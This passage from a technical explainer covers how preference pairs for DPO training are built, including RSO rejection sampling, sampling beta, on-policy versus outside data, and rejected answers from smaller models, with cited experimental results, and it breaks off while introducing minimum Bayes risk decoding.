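| A | 1.0 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| E | −0.6 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
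| Mean | | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The probabilities in the first $\beta=0.5$ column add up to 1.76. D's share of that total is 57%, which equals its probability under the optimal policy at the same $\beta$.

The "after D is gone" column reflects a change that Liu and colleagues make to the textbook method. Their program removes each accepted answer from the pool so that the eight it keeps are all different. At the start of each pass through the pool, it sets $r_{\max}$ to the highest remaining reward. Once D is gone, A has the highest reward, and B's chance of being accepted rises from 0.25 to 0.82. Every pass that runs to the end of the pool accepts at least one answer, so the program always collects all eight.

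Liu and colleagues prove that as the number of candidates goes to infinity, this procedure yields distinct samples from the optimal policy at the acceptance rate above. More precisely, the second sample comes from the optimal policy with the first answer excluded. The exclusion makes little difference for long texts, because each has a low probability, but it matters in the example because D has a probability of 57%.

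Suppose a builder forms a pair by drawing two distinct candidates of the five from the optimal policy at $\beta=0.5$. The pair will be D and one of the three paraphrases 84% of the time, two paraphrases 14% of the time, and D and E, the best and worst candidates, only about 1% of the time. RSO therefore mostly contrasts a good answer with a slightly less good one.

### What the sampling beta controls

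When the sampling beta is very large, every acceptance probability is close to 1, and the program keeps eight ordinary samples from the SFT model. When beta is close to zero, each pass keeps only the highest-scoring remaining candidate, so eight passes collect the top eight. Filtering for the top few candidates is therefore a special case of RSO. Lambert notes that ordinary "rejection sampling" has no canonical implementation, and credits RSO with a principled account of how it relates to other ways of learning from preferences.

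Between these limits, the builder sets the sampling beta according to how much they trust the reward model. Liu and colleagues recommend a small value if the reward model is accurate and robust and a larger one otherwise, and they choose the value by validation. They tried 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on the Reddit summaries, and 0.5 worked best. However, they measured this by win rate according to the same ranking model that had selected and labelled the pairs. This test can show that a beta is too large to make use of the reward model, but it is poor at showing that the builder should have trusted the model less.

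A value of $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. RSO's rewards are log odds, so at $\beta=0.5$ a candidate's acceptance probability is proportional to the square of its odds of beating the baseline. D's odds are 4.95 and A's are 2.72, so A's acceptance probability is $(2.72/4.95)^2 \approx 0.30$. If the rewards were a judge's grades from 1 to 10, the same $\beta$ would give an answer one grade below the best only a 14% chance of acceptance.

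Liu and colleagues set beta to 0.5 for sampling but 0.05 in the loss. If the labels follow Bradley-Terry and the model fits them perfectly, DPO produces the SFT model reweighted by $\exp(r/0.05)$. Among the five candidates, that policy gives D a probability of more than 99.99%, while the distribution that supplied the pairs gives it 57%. The pairs therefore come from the optimal policy for a different beta than the one in the loss. Training on a finite dataset normally stops well before such an extreme, so the mismatch may do little harm, but it weakens the claim that the pairs come from the policy that training estimates.

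### Where the working algorithm departs from the theory

The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of candidates, but RSO has only 64. The true $r_{\max}$, the highest reward of any possible text, is therefore unknown, and the program uses the highest reward in the pool instead. If there were an answer F with a reward of 2.6 that the SFT model happened not to produce, D's correct acceptance probability at $\beta=0.5$ would be 14% instead of 100%. The other four probabilities would shrink by the same factor, so the candidates' relative chances would not change. But a strict sampler would reject all five more than 75% of the time and keep drawing, while RSO takes the best of the candidates it already has.

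The acceptance rate can be very low. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) expresses it as $\exp(-g/\beta)$, where $g$ is the gap between the best reward and a typical one. With a gap of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, about one candidate in 22,000 is accepted, so a strict sampler would need about 176,000 candidates to accept eight. The "typical" reward in this formula is an exponential average, which gives more weight to the best answers, so using the ordinary average instead underestimates the acceptance rate. For the five candidates at $\beta=0.1$, the ordinary average is 0.86 below D's reward, which would give an acceptance rate of 0.02%. The real rate is 20%, because D makes up a fifth of the pool. For most real prompts, though, the best possible answer is far rarer than one in five.

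RSO keeps 8 of 64 candidates, which limits how much it can change the mix of answers. If $k$ of the 64 candidates share some property and all of them survive, their share rises from $k/64$ to $k/8$. No kind of answer can therefore become more than eight times as common among the survivors as it was in the pool, whatever the sampling beta. The optimal policy makes its best answers $M$ times as likely, where $1/M$ is the acceptance rate, so RSO can fully reproduce that policy only if the acceptance rate is at least $1/8$.

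When the rate is lower than that, the first pass usually accepts fewer than eight answers. The program then lowers $r_{\max}$ and fills the remaining places from the candidates left, which moves the selection closer to the top eight. When the rate is higher, the program usually stops before the end of the pool, because it considers the candidates in order and stops once it has eight. The program always accepts the top candidate if it reaches it, so RSO almost always keeps that candidate at low acceptance rates. In a pool of 64 with the running example's 35% acceptance rate, however, the program would typically stop after about 23 candidates and miss the best one in nearly two out of three cases.

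Xiong and colleagues warn that a poor approximation of the target distribution can make training work less well than ordinary DPO. They propose reaching the target through a series of intermediate distributions, each with a smaller $\beta$ than the last. For a gap of 1 and a final $\beta$ of 0.1, eleven steps would each accept about 40% of the candidates. But if each step only filtered the survivors of the one before, the overall acceptance rate would still be one in 22,000. The method needs fewer candidates only if each step draws fresh ones from a model that already approximates the previous distribution, which means training several times.

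Liu and colleagues also drew the candidates from a narrower distribution than the SFT model's own. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with top-k sampling, which considers only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Both settings favour text that was already likely. At this temperature, a token twice as probable as another becomes 2.7 times as probable. The acceptance rule corrects only for reward, so the accepted candidates approximate this narrower distribution reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, while the DPO loss still uses the SFT model as its reference.

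### Do the pairs have to come from the optimal policy?

Liu and colleagues justify their sampling with maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. They argue that estimating the optimal policy this way requires pairs drawn from that policy. If so, DPO on human comparisons of other models' answers would not be a proper maximum likelihood estimate.

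The equation that DPO fits does not support such a strong claim. It gives the probability of a label once the pair is known:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y_1)-\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y_2)\big).$$

Let the pairs come from any distribution $q$. The log-likelihood of one labelled pair under a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ is

$$\log q(y_w,y_l\mid x)+\log\sigma\big(\beta\{h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\}\big).$$

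Only the second term contains the model's parameters, so maximising the likelihood means minimising the DPO loss whatever $q$ is. Liu and colleagues note that the equation does not depend on how the pairs are generated.

The pairs do have to connect the answers with one another. Unlimited labels for (D, A), (A, B), (B, C) and (C, E) would reveal all four reward gaps, and so the five rewards up to a constant. Finding the optimal policy requires no other information about the rewards, so the pairs don't have to be sampled from that policy. Sampling from it would even make the task harder, because at $\beta=0.5$ fewer than 2% of the pairs would include E. Xiong and colleagues say informally that DPO needs infinite data covering the whole space of prompts and answers to reach the optimal policy.

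So almost any pairs would work with full coverage, unlimited data and a model that can represent the optimal policy, but none of these conditions holds for a real language model.

With limited data, errors about some answers do more harm than errors about others. If label noise makes A's reward look 0.5 too high, A's probability at $\beta=0.5$ rises from 17% to 36%, while the same error for E raises its probability only from 0.7% to 1.9%. Labels are therefore more useful on answers that the optimal policy would often give. A label also gives more information about the size of a reward gap when the comparison is close. That information is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a judge prefers the first answer. It is 0.23 for (D, A) and 0.09 for (D, E).

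This is probably the best argument for RSO's choice of pairs, but it assumes that the labels are noisy in the way Bradley-Terry describes. RSO's labels come from a ranking model whose mistakes may be systematic. The model is most likely to pick the wrong answer on close pairs, as in Pace and colleagues' experiment with random pairs.

If a model cannot represent the optimal policy, the mix of pairs in its training data changes what DPO learns, even with unlimited labels and perfect optimisation. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that DPO finds the closest match to the true rewards that the model can express, and that the number of comparisons for each pair determines what counts as close. If the model can express the true rewards exactly, the closest match is the right policy. Some mismatch is likely in practice, because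 a language model has billions of parameters but the number of possible texts is vastly larger.

They illustrate this with three answers: a best one with a reward of 3, a middling one with 2 and a poor one with 1. The model starts with equal probabilities and has a single parameter $\theta$. It gives the middling answer a probability proportional to $e^{\theta}$, the best $e^{-\theta}$ and the poor 1, so it can raise the middling answer only by lowering the best. Setting $\beta$ to 1 and minimising the DPO loss for different mixes of pairs gives these results:

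| Pairs in the dataset | Best | Middling | Poor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Middling against poor only | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.85 |
| All three pairs equally often | 48% | 21% | 31% | 2.17 |
| Middling against best only | 51% | 19% | 31% | 2.20 |
| Pairs drawn from the optimal policy | 52% | 17% | 30% | 2.22 |

Training on correct labels still makes the model worse when the data compare only the middling answer with the poor one. To fit those labels, the model has to raise the probability of the middling answer, and the probability of the best answer falls. Gopalan and colleagues point out that this happens despite coverage, since the starting model gives all three answers a reasonable probability.

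Drawing the pairs from the optimal policy does best here, which supports Liu and colleagues' choice, though the advantage over equal comparisons is small. Still, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty within the same one-parameter family has an average reward of about 2.42, well above anything in the table.

The mix of pairs also affects how fast training converges, and the optimal policy looks like a poor source of pairs for fast convergence. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) analyse an idealised DPO with exact gradients and a separate parameter for every answer. They prove that with uniformly random pairs, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step. With their mixed sampler, it shrinks quadratically, so near the solution the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step.

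The mixed sampler combines uniform pairs with pairs that take one answer in proportion to $e^{r}$ and the other in proportion to $e^{-r}$. For a reward gap $d$, the total weight on a pair works out as

$$2+e^{d}+e^{-d}=\frac{1}{p(1-p)},\qquad p=\sigma(d).$$

Near the solution, DPO corrects a given error in the gap in proportion to $p(1-p)$, so the correction weakens as pairs become more one-sided. The mixed sampler cancels this weakening exactly by giving such pairs more weight. For the five candidates, (D, E) gets 2.5 times the weight of (D, A), whereas RSO almost never produces (D, E). The analysis by Shi and colleagues assumes either known rewards or a policy that already approximates them, so it doesn't prove that pairs with wide gaps are better in practice. It does show that the pairs that give the most information per label can differ from the pairs that make training fastest.

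Even a perfect sampler would draw from the optimal policy for the reward model, which is not the optimal policy for people's real preferences. Liu and colleagues consider the reward model's optimal policy closer to the true one than either the SFT model or the human dataset is, and in their experiments RSO's pairs did outperform pairs from both. But suppose the reward model overrates D, whose true reward is 0.6. At $\beta=0.5$, the true optimal policy would give D 15%, while RSO's target still gives it 57%. Overrating an answer by one point multiplies its weight relative to the others by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 7.4 at a sampling beta of 0.5 and only 1.2 at 5. Labeling doesn't correct the error, because the same ranking model that accepted D will also label it the better answer in its pair.

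## Does it matter which model the pairs are drawn from?

In theory DPO can learn the optimal policy from pairs that any model wrote, provided the pairs connect all the answers and the labels follow Bradley-Terry. Liu and colleagues measured how much the source matters in practice. They started from T5-large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, and worked on two tasks. One was summarising Reddit posts, with 93,000 human comparisons. The other was replying helpfully in dialogues, with 161,000 training examples from Anthropic. They trained the model on pairs from three sources:

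- the existing human comparisons, whose answers came from other models
- eight samples from the SFT model, which the ranking model grouped into four labelled pairs
- eight candidates accepted from 64 by rejection sampling, with the same grouping and labelling

A larger Google model, PaLM 2-L, then compared each trained model's answers with the reference texts in the dataset. These are the win rates under the DPO loss, including a repeat with the larger T5-XXL as the trained model:

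| Source of the pairs | T5-large, summaries | T5-large, dialogue | T5-XXL, summaries | T5-XXL, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 67.7% | 24.0% | 85.0% | 52.8% |
| SFT samples | 69.0% | 39.6% | 85.7% | 66.8% |
| Rejection-sampled | 71.9% | 41.0% | 86.0% | 70.3% |

On dialogue, most of the gain comes from replacing the human pairs with relabelled SFT samples. That step adds 15.6 points for the small model and 14.0 for the large one, while rejection sampling adds 1.4 and 3.5. On summaries, relabelled samples add only 1.3 points for the small model and rejection sampling adds 2.8, while neither step adds as much as a point for the large model. Rejection sampling helps in all four columns, but by no more than 3.5 points. It helps the small model more on summaries and the large model more on dialogue.

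Replacing human comparisons with SFT samples changes the source of the answers, the labeller, the number of pairs and, for the summaries, the posts being summarised. The 15-point jump therefore can't be attributed to on-policy data alone. Switching from SFT samples to accepted candidates is a cleaner test because only the choice of candidates changes.

The three sources ranked in the same order under two other losses. The order also held when Liu and colleagues used the Reddit-trained models to build pairs from news articles (37.4%, 38.6% and 39.7%). Fine-tuning on only the best of the 64 samples reached 53.8% on summaries and 25.0% on dialogue. The dialogue result is slightly better than that of DPO on the human pairs.

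### Human raters and the automatic judge

Liu and colleagues also showed people three answers, one from each model, and asked them to pick the best and grade each from 1 to 5:

| Source of the pairs | Summaries: preferred | Summaries: grade | Dialogue: preferred | Dialogue: grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 21% | 3.84 | 15% | 3.04 |
| SFT samples | 10% | 3.74 | 22% | 3.21 |
| Rejection-sampled | 48% | 4.02 | 31% | 3.37 |

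On summaries, people liked the model trained on SFT samples least, although it had scored higher with the automatic judge than the model trained on human comparisons. By people's judgments, all of the improvement came from the rejection step. On dialogue, they found that sampling from the SFT model and adding rejection sampling helped about equally, so only the automatic judges support the finding that rejection sampling adds little there.

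The human evaluation was probably small. Three people judged each example, and the 47 raters did a median of 16 tasks each, which suggests a few hundred examples spread over four comparisons. With 60 examples in a comparison, a share of 31% has a standard error of about 6 points. The gap between 10% and 48% is too large to be chance, but the gap between 22% and 31% could be.

### More pairs or better pairs?

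The rejection-sampled pairs come from a pool of 64 candidates, while the SFT pairs come from only eight. To check whether the larger pool explains the gain, Liu and colleagues also trained T5-large on all 64. They formed pairs in two ways. In a single round, each candidate meets one opponent. In a tournament, the winners keep playing until one is left, and every match becomes a training pair. The results are for Reddit summaries:

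| Candidates | Pairing | Pairs per prompt | Win rate, ranking model | Win rate, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 SFT samples | Single round | 4 | 88.6% | 68.5% |
| 8 SFT samples | Tournament | 7 | 90.7% | 68.6% |
| 64 SFT samples | Single round | 32 | 88.9% | 68.8% |
| 64 SFT samples | Tournament | 63 | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| 8 accepted from 64 | Single round | 4 | 92.4% | 71.9% |
| 8 accepted from 64 | Tournament | 7 | 93.4% | 71.7% |

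Using eight times as many random pairs barely helped. A tournament over all 64 candidates did help, probably because strong candidates play more matches and so appear in more pairs. Rejection sampling got about the same result from four pairs as the tournament did from 63, so its clearest advantage is that training takes less compute. The remaining 0.8-point difference may be noise, since the judge gave the single-round model trained on eight SFT samples 68.5% here and 69.0% in the main comparison, even though its scores from the ranking model were identical.

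None of these comparisons tests whether accepting candidates at random is better than keeping the top eight. The closest is the sweep over the sampling beta, where 0.5 beat keeping the top eight, but only as scored by the ranking model. Those scores can be misleading. With the hinge loss from SLiC, an earlier method, the ranking model's win rate rose to 93.4% on rejection-sampled summaries while the judge's win rate fell to 69.3%.

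### Random acceptance of whole pairs

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, applied random acceptance to pairs instead of single answers. They wanted a shopping assistant to stop reasoning at length about simple requests. They sampled six candidates for each request, three with reasoning and three without. A candidate scored 1 for a correct tool call (a request to an outside program, such as a product search), minus a penalty for each sentence of reasoning. The penalty grew with the share of the six attempts that succeeded, so reasoning lowered the score more on easy requests.

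If the better answer in a pair leads by $\Delta$, and the widest lead for that prompt is $\Delta_{\max}$, the pair enters the dataset with probability

$$p=\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta-\Delta_{\max}}{\beta}\right).$$

Ada-RS's rule has the same form as RSO's but favours very different pairs. For the five candidates at $\beta=0.5$, (D, E) always enters, (A, E) enters 30% of the time and (D, A) only 4%. RSO mostly pairs D with a paraphrase. Ada-RS also measures every lead against the widest one for the same prompt, so even a prompt with nearly equal candidates contributes a pair.

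With Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the results depended on beta as follows:

| Sampling beta | Pairs accepted | Correct tool calls | Answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 84.1% | 50.6% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 86.3% | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 89.2% | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 23% | 89.7% | 17.0% |
| About 0 | 10% | 90.0% | 13.0% |

When beta is near zero, the rule keeps only the pair with the widest gap for each prompt, which is best-worst pairing. Accuracy was highest there, so adding randomness did not improve it. A beta of 0.1 gave the least reasoning, but the amount of reasoning doesn't change steadily with beta, and each setting appears to have been run only once.

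The loss mattered more than the acceptance rule. Ge and colleagues added a supervised term to keep the likelihood of good answers from falling. Without it, at a beta of 0.1, accuracy was 63.8% and the model reasoned about every request. A version that drew fresh samples throughout reinforcement learning reached 88.0% accuracy, about the same as DPO on a fixed set of pairs.

### Why the source could matter

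Two papers from 2024 set out the main arguments for on-policy data. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared training methods on small artificial problems and full language models. Sampling from the model as it trains helped, and so did a loss that makes some answers less likely as well as others more likely. Both mattered most when the best answers were unlikely under the starting model. Fresh samples then let the model move towards those answers in stages. When the best answers were already likely, ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed dataset could do well.

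Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, gave a theoretical reason, based on coverage. A reference model covers a policy $\pi$ if, for some constant $C$,

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C.$$

The policy may therefore give no answer more than $C$ times the probability that the reference model gives it. Song and colleagues prove that DPO on a fixed dataset needs this bound to hold for every possible policy. Reinforcement learning with fresh samples needs it only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model.

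Suppose a dataset built from the five candidates contains no pair with E. The optimal policy at $\beta=0.5$ gives E less than 1%. A policy that halves the probabilities of the other four answers and gives the remainder to E would give E about 50%, but its DPO loss would be exactly the same because the ratios among the other four haven't changed. A method that samples from the model during training would soon produce E, score it and lower its probability.

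Song and colleagues proposed HyPO, a hybrid that trains with DPO on fixed pairs but uses fresh samples to control the KL divergence. On Reddit summaries, it had a higher win rate than DPO and stayed closer to the reference model.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that coverage improves during training when the model supplies new pairs after each update. A learner that samples only from the starting model can have an exponentially larger overhead. RSO belongs to this slower group because it draws all its candidates from the SFT model.

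*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the choice of pairs affects what DPO learns even with unlimited data, unless preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly. Suppose judges prefer D to A 80% of the time and A to C 80% of the time, but are evenly split between D and C. No Bradley-Terry rewards fit all three figures, because the first two imply that D beats C 94% of the time. Training on only (D, A) and (A, C) ranks C last, while training on only (D, A) and (D, C) ranks C level with D and above A. More labels for the same pairs would not reconcile the two rankings, because the labels are already accurate.

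### Tests of a model's own answers against other models' answers

The experiments of 2025 don't give one answer for all models. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds of DPO. The outside pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with answers from 17 models, GPT-4 among them. The same preference model labelled all the pairs, own and outside alike. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

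| First round | Second round | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Outside answers | – | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own answers | – | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Outside answers | Outside answers | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Outside answers | Own answers | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Llama-3, which had already been through preference training, gained three times as much from its own answers as from outside ones. Zephyr, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, gained less than half as much from its own answers as from outside ones. But after a round of training on outside answers, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own answers and only 3.0 from more outside ones. Phi-2 changed so little that its results may be noise.

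Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages, in which a model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer and later needs good answers close to its own. A difference in sampling may explain why the results for Zephyr seem to conflict with Tajwar and colleagues' finding that fresh samples help most when good answers are rare. Tajwar and colleagues include methods that sample throughout training, while Sun and colleagues drew one batch per round, and a weak model's single batch may contain too few good answers to learn from.

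The type of task matters too. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) kept the training method and the number of pairs fixed and changed only the source. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on the model's own answers gave a win rate 5.7 points higher on maths prompts and 7.0 higher on coding than training on outside answers, but 2.9 points lower on creative writing and 3.3 lower on personal recommendations. Each category has only a fraction of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Over all prompts, the win rates were similar, at 27.3% for the model's own answers and 27.9% for outside ones.

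Mixing the sources did better than either alone. Li and Khashabi drew answers from both with equal probability and reached 29.4%. For Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which had not yet had preference training, the mix scored 20.6%, compared with 15.2% for its own answers, 14.2% for outside ones and 18.1% for HyPO. *AIR* (2025) tested a stricter mix on the same Tulu model, with one answer from the model and one from outside in every pair. Averaged over its benchmarks, this scored 1.4 points higher than using only outside answers and 2.6 higher than using only the model's own. *AIR* used four pairs per prompt in every setting and matched the score gaps, so differences in the number of pairs or the score gaps can't explain the result.

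Outside answers may help partly because they are better than the model's own. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) varied the quality of the chosen and rejected answers separately. Results improved steadily with the quality of the chosen answer, while the quality of the rejected one had no consistent effect. This explanation would fit *CroCo*, where the outside answers came from a smaller model and hardly helped. DPO on those answers still beat supervised fine-tuning on the same model's data.

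### Rejected answers from smaller models

When a stronger model writes the chosen answers, a common recipe is to use the trained model's own mistakes as the rejected ones. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, found that a smaller model's mistakes work better. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes to write code, first by supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's solutions and then with DPO on 24,248 new problems. The chosen answer was always a GPT-4o solution that passed the tests, and the rejected one always failed at least one test. Only the model that wrote the rejected answers changed. The scores are the share of sampled solutions that passed the tests on 5,000 new problems:

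| Model in training | No rejected answers | Rejected: its own, before fine-tuning | Rejected: its own, after fine-tuning | Rejected: smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3% | 54.6% | 52.7% | 57.4–58.5% |
| 14B | 60.9% | 59.6% | 58.2% | 61.6–62.6% |
| 32B | 64.5% | 63.9% | 63.1% | 64.7–65.5% |
| 72B | 65.0% | 65.9% | 65.1% | 66.7–67.5% |

The first column shows continued fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone. For models up to 32B, using the model's own mistakes as rejected answers was worse than using no rejected answers. All 18 combinations that used rejected answers from a smaller Qwen model beat both kinds of own mistakes, and generating those answers took 2 to 108 times less computation. When Cai and colleagues gradually replaced the 14B model's own mistakes with those of a 1B Llama model, the score rose from 59.7% to 63.3%.

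One explanation is that a model's own mistakes resemble the correct answer too closely. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, the model's near miss may find the maximum correctly but never return less than zero, so it fails when every number is negative. Training the model to reject that program also makes it less likely to produce the correct step of finding the maximum. A weaker model's program might return the smallest number instead, and rejecting that does less damage.

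Several controls support this. For the 14B model, replacing the rejected answers with gibberish gave a score of 60.9%, no better than using no rejected answers. Using incorrect programs written for other problems gave 62.0%, and shuffling the tokens within those programs still gave 61.7%, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on the specific error. Cai and colleagues also drew eight wrong programs per problem from the same small model. Choosing those to which the model being trained assigned low probability gave 63.1%, compared with 61.9% for high-probability ones.

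The choice of source model made little difference when the 72B model gave its single most likely answer instead of a random sample. It solved 68.3% of the problems after training on its original version's mistakes and 68.1% to 68.6% after training on smaller models' mistakes. On maths problems, training on the best smaller model's mistakes usually worked better than training on the original version's, but training on some of the other smaller models' mistakes did not.

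More importantly for self-generated datasets, GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer. *3D-Properties* (2024) did test pairs in which the model being trained wrote both answers to a maths problem. In each of four comparisons, these pairs beat by three to four points those with a textbook solution as the chosen answer and the model's own mistake as the rejected one. Both papers find that an outside chosen answer and the model's own mistake make a poor pair. *3D-Properties* replaced the chosen answer and the other paper replaced the rejected one, but neither directly compares the two changes.

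### A teacher's answers among the model's own

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, mixed the two sources differently. They reimplemented Direct Nash Optimization, a 2024 method that aims for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In practice it is repeated DPO. In each of three rounds, the current model writes five answers per prompt and GPT-4o, the teacher, adds a sixth. GPT-4o then grades all six from 0 to 6. Answers graded 5 or more can be the chosen answer in a pair, and the rejected answer is usually graded at least two points lower. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%.

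In a separate set of runs, Tsai and colleagues removed parts of the method:

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9% | 41.8% |
| Without the teacher's answers | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| Teacher's answer always chosen | 35.2% | 42.0% |
| Chosen answers only from the teacher | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Without the teacher's answers, the model gained 5.3 points over its starting level, 6.9 fewer than with them. Always marking the teacher's answer as better reduced the score even more. That rule sometimes gives the wrong label, and more often as the model improves. In the main Llama run, the model's own answers were the chosen ones in 49% of new pairs in the first round and 72% in the third. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern with Zephyr, where outside answers helped most at the start.

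Pairs from older versions of the model were also useful, so strictly on-policy data was again not the best choice. The method reuses some pairs from earlier rounds, and leaving them out lowered performance by 9.9 points compared with a matching run.

Another set of runs varied the minimum gap in grades:

| Minimum gap | Pairs | Teacher's answer chosen | Average grade of rejected answers | Length-controlled win rate |
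|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 30% | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 30% | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 38% | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 38% | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 35% | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The win rate hardly changed when the number of pairs fell by a factor of 82. A cap of 2,000 training steps per round limited how much the larger sets could contribute. Even so, 1,815 pairs with very wide gaps did as well as tens of thousands with narrower ones.

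These results are tentative because each comes from a single run. GPT-4o was also the teacher, grader, opponent and final judge, so its answers may have helped partly by teaching the model to sound like GPT-4o. Removing the teacher's answers hardly changes the raw win rates, so most of the 6.9-point difference depends on the correction for length. The run with a minimum gap of 2 also scored 6.2 points lower than the full method did in the other set of runs, which used the same gap but different code. That difference is nearly as large as the effect of removing the teacher.

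## How does minimum Bayes risk rank candidates without scoring each one alone?

Best-of-N selection and RSO both depend on a reward model, so if that model scores D too highly, both favour D. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) instead ranks each candidate by how well it agrees with the others. This requires a way to compare two answers, but not a separate score for each one.

### Expected utility

Suppose someone must give an answer $h$ without knowing the ideal answer $y$. A utility function $u(h,y)$ measures how good $h$ would be if $y$ were the ideal answer. Decision theory recommends the answer with the highest expected utility, which is the average of $u(h,y)$ over all possible $y$, weighted by how likely each one is to be ideal. MBR takes the language model's own probabilities as the weights:

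$$y_{\text{MBR}}=\arg\max_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[u(h,y)\big].$$

The name comes from an equivalent problem, minimising the expected loss, or risk, where the loss is one minus the utility.

Nobody can average over every possible text, so MBR estimates the expectation from $S$ random samples, a technique known as Monte Carlo estimation:

$$\hat\mu(h)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}u\big(h,y^{(s)}\big),\qquad y^{(s)}\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x).$$

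A translation metric normally compares a machine's output with a human-written reference. Minimum Bayes risk instead uses the model's own samples $y^{(s)}$ as pseudo-references. The candidates are usually the same samples, so each answer is both a candidate and a pseudo-reference for the others.

For the running example, let the utility be a similarity between 0 and 1:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Average over the other four | Reward |
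|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.90 | – | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.80 | – | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | – | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.6 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | 0.28 | −0.6 |

MBR picks A, and D comes fourth despite having the highest reward. Some versions also compare each candidate with itself, but adding a similarity of 1 to every row would not change the order.

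D loses because no other sample resembles it. Suppose the model had also produced three paraphrases of D, each with a similarity of 0.90 to D and 0.40 to A. D would then average 0.59 and A 0.52. The ranking therefore depends on how often the model gives each kind of answer, as well as on what the answers contain.

### From lists of translations to random samples

In *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, Kumar and Byrne (2004) brought the method to translation after researchers had used it in speech recognition and parsing. They tried losses that compared words, word alignments or parse trees, and showed on Chinese-to-English translation that MBR could tune a system to a particular measure of quality. They took their candidates from a list of the system's most probable translations.

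Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, used random samples instead. MAP decoding searches for the single most probable output, which earlier work had found is often the empty string for translation models. Eikema and Aziz argued that this search was largely at fault, not the model. On test sentences, 1,000 samples covered on average only 7% to 9% of the probability for translation between English and German, and less than 1% for Nepali and Sinhala. Because the probability is spread so thinly, it is almost arbitrary which translation ranks as most probable.

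Counting how often each translation was sampled doesn't reliably separate the empty string from reasonable translations. When the empty string turned up in a set of 1,000 samples, it usually appeared once, and often every other translation in the set was unique too. Minimum Bayes risk gives the empty string a low average utility because it resembles none of the reasonable translations, which do resemble one another.

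With 30 samples, MBR averaged 28.8 points on the translation metric METEOR across the test sets, compared with 22.4 for a single sample and 28.6 for beam search, the standard approximation to MAP decoding. MBR beat beam search on average for Nepali and Sinhala but scored lower for German, with 34.4 against 37.1. The comparison slightly favors MBR because METEOR was also its utility function.

A follow-up, *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Eikema and Aziz, 2021), increased the number of samples from 30 to 405. Translation quality kept rising, both on the metric used as the utility and on a different one. By contrast, searching more thoroughly for the most probable translation tends to make translations worse.

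Eikema and Aziz also separated candidates from pseudo-references. Candidates can come from any source, but pseudo-references should be plain samples from the model. Using beam search, or sampling that leaves out improbable tokens, biased the estimates. Sampling at a temperature below 1, as many preference-data recipes do, should have a similar effect because it measures agreement within a narrower distribution than the policy's own.

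### Majority voting and self-consistency pairs

The strictest utility function gives 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of $h$ is then just its probability:

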